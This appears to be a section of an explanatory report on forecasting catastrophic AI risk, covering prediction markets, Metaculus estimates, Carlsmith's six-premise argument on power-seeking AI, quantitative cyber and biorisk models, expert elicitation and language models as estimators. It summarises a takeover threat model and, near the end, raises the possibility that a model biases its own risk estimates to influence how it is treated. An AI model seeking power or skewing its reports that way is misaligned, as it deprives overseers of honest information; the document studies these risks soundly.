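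A tournament usually records forecasts at fixed times, whereas a market price can change within minutes of news. Markets also let confident people bet more, and anyone who thinks a price is wrong can profit by correcting it. For existential risk, Karger and colleagues still prefer to collect forecasts directly and combine them statistically. Earlier research found that this method tends to beat markets on questions that stay open for months or years.

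A market on extinction has a more basic problem, which is that nobody can collect on a correct bet that extinction will happen. Suppose a share that pays $1 if AI wipes out humanity costs 10 cents, and the opposite share costs 90 cents. The second share pays $1 in every future in which its buyer can spend it, so a trader who cares only about the payoff should buy it at any price below $1, even if they think extinction is more likely than not. The price of the extinction share should therefore fall towards zero whatever traders believe. Play money doesn't solve this, because nobody would be alive to benefit from a high score.

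People would survive a smaller disaster to collect their winnings, but a distant deadline ties up their money for decades. Suppose a market gives an AI catastrophe by 2100 a 10% chance, and a trader is sure the right figure is 5%. She can pay 90 cents for a share that pays $1 if there is no catastrophe. By her estimate the share is worth 95 cents on average, which earns her less than 0.1% a year. At 4% interest, 90 cents in a bank would grow to about $16 by 2100, so neither she nor anyone else has a financial reason to correct the price.

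In early 2025, Manifold's questions on whether AI would wipe out humanity before 2060, 2080, 2100 and 2150 all had prices between 12% and 13%. These prices imply hardly any danger between 2060 and 2150, probably because most traders had some opinion about the next few decades but nothing to gain from working out the risk after that.

Markets with few traders can even contradict themselves. In early 2025, Manifold's traders gave a 56% chance that an AI disaster would kill at least 10,000 people before 2029, but only a 55% chance that one would kill at least 1,000. Every disaster that kills 10,000 people also kills 1,000, so the second probability can't be lower. A trader could have paid 55 cents for a share in the 1,000-death question and 44 cents for a share against the 10,000-death question, or 99 cents in total:

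| Deaths in the worst disaster | 1,000-death share pays | Share against 10,000 deaths pays | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1,000 | $0 | $1 | 1 cent |
| 1,000 to 9,999 | $1 | $1 | $1.01 |
| 10,000 or more | $1 | $0 | 1 cent |

The trader can't lose, but the guaranteed profit is only 1% over almost four years. These markets each had fewer than 15 traders, so even a small purchase moves the price and may erase the profit. A contradiction of one percentage point can therefore last a long time, and differences of a few points between such markets aren't meaningful.

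### A market that closes before the answer

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who considers extinction from AI very likely, designed a Manifold market to avoid the problem that traders who correctly bet on extinction would not be alive to collect their winnings. The question is whether AI will wipe out humanity before 2030, but the market closes around the start of 2027 without an answer, and Manifold returns everyone's stakes. Until then, profits and losses count towards a trader's current wealth, so someone who buys at 10% and sells at 15% has more play money to use on other questions.

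Traders can now profit from a higher price without waiting for extinction, but to do so they have to predict what other traders will think in a few months. The market therefore has the same weakness as reciprocal scoring. If everyone expects a frightening product launch to raise the price, the price will rise whether or not the launch makes extinction more likely.

In early 2025, Yudkowsky's market gave extinction before 2030 a 13% chance, while an ordinary Manifold market on almost the same question gave 5%. If the ordinary market rewards bets on survival, one would expect its estimate to be lower. But Yudkowsky's followers may also be more likely to find his market and to share his pessimism. Separating the two explanations would require randomly assigning traders from the same pool to the two kinds of market.

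### Metaculus's two-step estimate

Metaculus awards points rather than trading shares, so nobody has to tie up money there. Its Ragnarök series, named after the end of the world in Norse myth, breaks the risk into steps. One question is whether the human population will fall by at least 10% within any five years this century. Another is whether AI will be the main cause if that happens. In early 2025, the forecasts were 33% and 40%, which gives

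P(AI catastrophe) = 0.33 × 0.4 = 13%.

This is close to the XPT experts' 12% and six times the superforecasters' 2.13%. The forecasters behind it disagreed widely, with the middle half ranging from 14% to 52% on the first question and from 15% to 75% on the second. If the June 2026 forecast of 25% were used for AI's share, and the chance of a catastrophe from any cause stayed at 33%, the result would be about 8%.

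Splitting the question may help people think, because they can consider pandemics and wars before deciding how much of the danger to attribute to AI. But the points give forecasters little reason to answer the second question carefully. It is scored only if a catastrophe kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and few survivors would care about their forecasting scores.

A third question in the series is whether an AI catastrophe, if it happens, will kill at least 95% of humanity. The forecast in early 2025 was 50%, which implies a probability of between 6% and 7% for a disaster of that size. This is compatible with the platform's 2% forecast for fewer than 5,000 survivors, since killing 95% of people would leave about 400 million alive.

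Forecasts from early 2025 on another Metaculus question are harder to reconcile with that 2%. The forecast existential risk was 50% if the first general AI system arrived between 2025 and 2030, 29% for the 2030s, 12% for 2040 to 2060, and 8% for 2060 to 2100. If such a system arrives at any time this century, the total risk has to be at least 8%, however likely each period is. "Existential" may cover more than extinction, and different people answered each question. But quoting only the 2% or only the 50% would give very different impressions of what Metaculus forecasters believed.

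## Risk models built from expert estimates

Someone who gives AI catastrophe a 13% chance has combined many judgements into one number, so others can't see which judgements matter most. Metaculus's two-step estimate separates the chance of a catastrophe from AI's share of it. Risk models go further by breaking the path to harm into steps, collecting an estimate for each, and calculating a combined result. Nuclear engineers have long used this approach. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which estimated the chance of a catastrophic reactor failure from the chances of many smaller failures.

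### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known example for AI comes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who was then working at Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy and persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could achieve by gaining power over people. He divides the path from such systems to existential catastrophe by 2070 into six premises. Each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true, so the probability of the whole chain is their product:

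| Premise | Probability, given the earlier ones | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than flawed ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in ways that together cause, say, more than $1 trillion of damage (in 2021 dollars) | 65% | 14% |
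| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The $1 trillion threshold is only the fourth step. These probabilities imply a 14% chance of damage on that scale, more than twice the chance of the final catastrophe. A reader who saw only the trillion-dollar figure in a comparison of forecasts could easily mistake it for Carlsmith's definition of catastrophe.

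The 5% also covers only one route to disaster. It leaves out, for example, a dictator who uses obedient AI and a deliberate decision to share power with AI systems. Carlsmith warned that his premises were too imprecise for a prediction market and that his estimates were unstable. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Raising only the two 40% estimates to 57% would be enough to double the original 5%.

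### Do long chains make everything look unlikely?

In 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Trump had to get through six stages, and Silver gave him a 50% chance at each. *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (2016) recounts Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that Silver should have estimated each stage on the assumption that Trump had passed the earlier ones. A candidate who has survived five stages is probably much stronger than he first appeared, so his chance at the sixth should be well above 50%.

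Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* describes further problems. There may be other routes to the outcome, so some of the listed stages may be unnecessary. For example, Trump won enough delegates to avoid the contested convention that was supposed to be his last obstacle. People also tend to choose moderate probabilities, so a sceptic can lower the estimate by listing more stages. If six stages each have a true probability of 80%, the chance of all six happening is 26%, but a cautious expert who rates each at 70% would put it at 12%. In *The multiple stage fallacy*, Yudkowsky advises against this style of reasoning altogether.

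The usual reply is that multiplying conditional probabilities is correct and any error lies in the estimates or the choice of steps. Carlsmith himself acknowledged that people may find it hard to imagine how their views would change if the earlier premises turned out to be true, and he wrote an appendix to guard against some of the biases in many-step arguments.

Assuming that the earlier premises are true can raise or lower the probability of a later one. If AI systems had already done $1 trillion of damage, people would have learned that their safeguards were inadequate, which is a reason to raise the probability of the fifth premise above 40%. But Carlsmith thinks serious failures could also lead to product recalls, new laws and international bans, which is a reason to lower it. He points out that nuclear accidents contributed to a large reduction in the use of nuclear power in countries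 such as the United States.

The number of steps is partly a choice. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) restates the argument as a slightly different set of claims, including one that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use. Researchers could measure how the number of steps affects the estimates by giving half of a panel the path in three steps and the other half the same path in six. If the products of the six-step group's probabilities were much lower, part of the result would come from the format.

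Chains lower the probability of whatever conclusion they lead to, whether optimistic or pessimistic. A safety case, for example, is a structured argument that an AI system is safe enough to use. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined a fragment of one with seven components. To be 95% confident in its conclusion, they needed to be 99.3% confident in every component (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the opposite bias, in which someone makes an event look likely by listing many ways it could happen. Ten independent routes with a 5% chance each give the event a total probability of about 40%.

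### From a test score to an estimate of damage

Carlsmith assigned his probabilities himself, and nothing in the argument specifies how they should change when a company releases a more capable model. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, try to make that connection. Most of them work at SaferAI, an AI safety organisation, and they developed the method on cyberattacks. It has six steps:

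1. Choose scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack. The categories in the paper allow 560 combinations, so the researchers keep only a few that are plausible and representative.
2. Break each scenario into parameters: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that each stage of an attack succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack.
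3. Estimate every parameter for a world in which attackers make little or no use of AI, with the help of past incidents.
4. Choose an indicator of AI capability for each parameter. This is usually a benchmark, a standard set of tasks on which researchers test AI models.
5. Ask experts how the parameter would change if attackers had an AI model of a given ability.
6. Combine the estimates in a simulation.

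The fifth step links test scores to harm. The researchers rank the benchmark's tasks by difficulty and select about five. For each one, an expert assumes that it is the hardest task the model can reliably solve (more than nine times out of ten) and estimates the parameter, for example the chance that a criminal group with access to the model could write a certain kind of malicious software. The estimates give points on a curve. When the researchers test a new model, they can use its score to read the parameter off the curve without asking the experts again.

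In this invented example with three parameters, criminal groups disable hospitals' computers and demand money to restore them. The brackets give the range that an expert is 90% sure contains the true value.

| | Without AI | With an AI model that solves the chosen task |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks per year | 100 (50–200) | 150 (75–300) |
| Chance that an attack succeeds | 5% (2.5–10%) | 8% (4–16%) |
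| Damage per successful attack | $4 million ($1–16 million) | $5 million ($1.25–20 million) |
| **Damage per year** | **$20 million ($3.7–109 million)** | **$60 million ($11–328 million)** |

Multiplying the middle estimates gives 100 × 0.05 × $4 million = $20 million. Multiplying the three lowest values gives $1.25 million and multiplying the three highest gives $320 million, but that range is too wide, because all three parameters are unlikely to be at the same extreme at once. A Monte Carlo simulation instead draws a random value for each parameter from its range, multiplies them, and repeats this thousands of times. The last row shows the middle 90% of the results if the parameters vary independently and each is as likely to be twice its middle value as half of it.

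In this example, AI triples the middle estimate but raises the probability that yearly damage exceeds $100 million about fivefold, from 6% to 31%. A regulator with a limit of $100 million would learn more from those percentages than from the middle estimates.

The simulation also shows which estimate deserves more research. The highest estimate of damage per attack is sixteen times the lowest, compared with four times for each of the other two parameters, so damage accounts for two-thirds of the uncertainty in the total (measured as variance on a logarithmic scale). Better data on damage would therefore narrow the result more than better data on the number of attacks.

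### What the simulation leaves out

Treating parameters as independent can greatly understate the risk. If the values in the example's three ranges always rose and fell together, the chance of damage above $100 million without AI would be 17% instead of 6%. Parameters are likely to be linked in practice. Jackson and colleagues point out that an AI model that is good at creating malicious software is probably also good at avoiding detection. Estimating all the links takes a lot of work, since five parameters form ten pairs and ten form 45.

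Murray and colleagues account for some of this. Their estimates for each stage of an attack assume that the earlier stages have succeeded. Each run of the simulation takes all its values from a single expert, so an expert who is pessimistic about everything stays pessimistic throughout the run. Using one expert per run also avoids the problem with LEAP's harm event, where multiplying two medians could combine the views of different people. But the model doesn't link the chance of success to the number of attackers, although easier attacks would probably attract more criminals.

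The authors also expect their method to underestimate the total risk where rare attacks cause enormous damage, because the ranges describe uncertainty about average damage rather than how much damage varies between attacks. A model built from a few scenarios also leaves out the risk from other scenarios. For these reasons, participants in the workshop behind Jackson and colleagues' paper thought many current models may give only a lower bound on risk. A lower bound can help a company decide which defence to strengthen first, but it can't show that a system is safe enough to release.

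There is some evidence that the process catches bad estimates. The researchers secretly falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert for review, along with the reasons for them, and he objected to all three. The test covered only one reviewer in one field, and it showed that he could recognise an implausible number, which is easier than producing an accurate one.

### The IDEA protocol

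Murray and colleagues collect their estimates with the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), which is related to the Delphi method. Each expert first studies the evidence and answers alone. The experts then discuss their answers and challenge one another's reasoning. Each makes a second, private estimate, and the organisers combine these, so the experts don't have to agree.

For each quantity, the protocol has a question with four parts:

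1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you that the true value lies between your lowest and highest?

The format is meant to reduce overconfidence by making experts consider how the answer could be very low or very high before they give a best guess. People who start from a best guess often add only a small margin on each side. The fourth part lets organisers compare experts who interpret "plausible" differently.

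Suppose an expert's best guess for the chance of a successful attack is 8%, and they are 60% confident that the true value is between 4% and 16%. Organisers commonly convert this into a 90% range by multiplying the distance on each side of the best guess by 90 ÷ 60, or 1.5, which gives 2% to 20%. This rule of thumb could produce a negative probability if the original range were wider, and organisers would have to cut it off at zero.

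A model may have dozens of parameters, each with estimates for about five levels of AI ability, and can require up to a month of part-time work from people who understand both AI and the danger in question. Murray and colleagues therefore spread the two rounds over a longer period. They also don't ask how AI would change a stage of an attack if that stage already succeeds more than 85% of the time without AI.

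### Weighting experts by their answers

In each run of the simulation, every expert has the same chance of supplying the values, so a careful expert counts no more than a careless one. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed an alternative, the classical model, which weights experts by how well they answer questions whose answers the organisers already know.

Experts give three values for each of these calibration questions: one that they think the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, one with a 50% chance and one with a 95% chance. Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert should find about one true answer below the lowest value, nine in each of the two middle intervals, and one above the highest value. The model measures the gap between this pattern and the expert's results with

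I = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ ÷ pᵢ),

where *sᵢ* is the share of true answers in interval *i* and *pᵢ* is the expected share (5%, 45%, 45% or 5%). The accuracy score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.

An expert whose counts are 2, 8, 9 and 1 gets an accuracy score of about 0.83, because luck could easily explain such a small deviation. Counts of 5, 5, 5 and 5 mean that half the true answers fell outside ranges that should have contained 90% of them, and the score drops to about 0.00014. The model multiplies accuracy by a second score for narrow ranges, since otherwise an expert could do well by giving uselessly wide ones. Accuracy affects the product much more, so the overconfident expert would have almost no influence on the result. Organisers can also give zero weight to anyone below a minimum accuracy score.

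The model needs calibration questions that resemble the real ones, with answers that the experts can't remember or look up. Engineers can use unpublished measurements from similar equipment, but there are few equivalents for AI. Nobody has data on past AI catastrophes, and even in cybersecurity, sources often disagree about how much damage an attack caused. Questions about AI's benchmark scores are plentiful, but as with the XPT's short-term questions, answering them well is weak evidence of good judgement about AI's dangers.

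### AI and epidemics

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 study that linked AI test results to harm in fewer steps. In the study, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then estimated how this chance would change if AI reached certain abilities, and if governments and companies adopted certain safeguards.

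| Assumption | Median expert's chance in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| AI lets half of non-experts do the work needed to make a dangerous virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening by suppliers of synthetic genetic material | 0.4% |

The safeguards would remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage point increase in the third row, or almost 90%. If the yearly chances stayed constant, 0.3% a year would add up to about 3% over ten years, and 1.5% a year would add up to 14%.

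The generalist forecasters' results were similar to the experts'. In the XPT tournament, by contrast, superforecasters generally gave lower estimates of biological risk than specialists did (Williams, *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*). The shorter horizon and much lower threshold may have left less room for disagreement about how civilisation would respond to a disaster.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* makes a more detailed calculation, using a simple model based on historical cases and expert estimates. In this model, if AI made the necessary laboratory skills considerably more common among science students, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist might rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. These probabilities are lower than the panel's, as expected for a narrower event, but the sixfold increase is close to the panel's fivefold one. Experts and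 forecasters who reviewed the calculation gave similar median ranges. They had already seen the paper's numbers, so anchoring may explain some of the agreement.

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports in its abstract that the median respondent didn't expect AI to match the top team of virologists, one of the study's conditions, until after 2030. Testing showed that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the median expert's estimate should have been 1.5% once that condition was met.

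A later survey suggests that forecasters didn't react that strongly. Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists after August 2025 for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Their median probability for a human-caused outbreak in 2028 was still 0.3%, even though the definition was slightly broader and accepted $1 trillion in damage as an alternative to 100,000 deaths. The respondents may not have been the same people as in the earlier survey, and some may not have known about the o3 result. Even so, the finding is a reason to be careful with forecasts of how much a future test result will change people's minds.

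The second survey's forecasts could also be checked against a real outcome, which risk models usually lack. Researchers had randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory tasks over eight weeks, either with the internet alone or with the internet and mid-2025 AI models. The forecasters predicted the results before seeing them.

| Share of novices who completed all three main tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
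|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The difference between the two groups of novices wasn't statistically significant, so the trial found no clear benefit from AI. Newer models might have a larger effect. The superforecasters' predictions were closest to the trial's result and the virologists' were furthest from it, but there were only 17 virologists, so the gaps between the groups of forecasters could also be due to chance.

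Questions like these could serve as calibration questions for a version of Cooke's model. Parry and colleagues identified the 15 people who did best on 12 questions about the trial. Their median probability for the outbreak was 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for everyone, so giving them more weight would lower the estimated risk somewhat. But the 12 questions came from one experiment, and expecting novices to struggle would have been enough to do well on many of them.

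After learning the results, 65 people estimated the outbreak risk again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%. A novice's laboratory skill is only one factor in whether an epidemic occurs, so someone could misjudge it badly without being equally wrong about the final risk.

### Language models in place of experts

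Few people know both AI and a field such as virology or hacking well. Jackson and colleagues describe a workshop in which 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance discussed who else could supply the estimates. They considered superforecasters but doubted that skill at general forecasting would extend to a technical step in a cyberattack, although the laboratory trial is some evidence that it might.

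The workshop's other candidates were language models. Murray and colleagues gave one model five invented profiles of cybersecurity experts, such as a "red team operator" who breaks into companies' systems to test their defences. For each profile, the model analysed a benchmark task, estimated how much an AI that could solve it would help an attacker, and then checked its estimate for over- or underconfidence. The researchers averaged the five estimates. Barrett and colleagues ran an entire Delphi process with language models. They argue that others can reproduce such a process and inspect its reasoning more easily than a human panel's.

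Early tests were encouraging in some respects. The model's estimates tracked the difficulty of tasks and changed in sensible directions when the researchers described more skilled attackers or better defences. The estimated effects of AI differed by at most 3.6 percentage points between two benchmarks of similar abilities. The model's output also closely matched the views of one of two groups of human experts on the trend and the reasons for it.

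These results mostly show that the estimates are consistent, which does not make them accurate. The agreement with one human group is hard to interpret because the two human groups differed from each other, and nobody knows which was right. In another comparison, the model gave much lower estimates than the human experts of how useful an AI that had mastered one hacking benchmark would be to real attackers. Jackson and colleagues also cite research that found language models biased towards subjects common in their training data, and inconsistent from one model to another.

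Adding more profiles may not help much. If the errors of any two profiles have a correlation of 0.8, then averaging five of them is only as informative as averaging about 1.2 independent experts:

effective number of experts = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × correlation] = 5 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.8) ≈ 1.2.

With 50 profiles, the number is still about 1.2. Human experts also share mistakes, but people with different careers probably share fewer of them than different profiles played by one model do.

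A more basic worry is that a very capable model might recognise that its estimates of AI risk will affect how companies treat models like it, and might bias those estimates. Jackson and colleagues don't think this rules out using models as estimators, but they want human oversight and more validation. They add that policymakers may distrust a language model's estimate even when it is as accurate as a person's.

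Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that governments should prepare for many possible AI crises without ranking them by likelihood. Even without estimating probabilities, the team had time to rate only 13 of 65 government capabilities, and it tried using language models as additional raters.

A fair comparison would put the same questions to human experts and language models before the outcome is known. Murray and colleagues hope to register predictions in advance for experiments on how much AI helps people with cyber tasks, and these could include predictions from both experts and models. The laboratory trial is less suitable because its results are now public and a newer model may have been trained on them.
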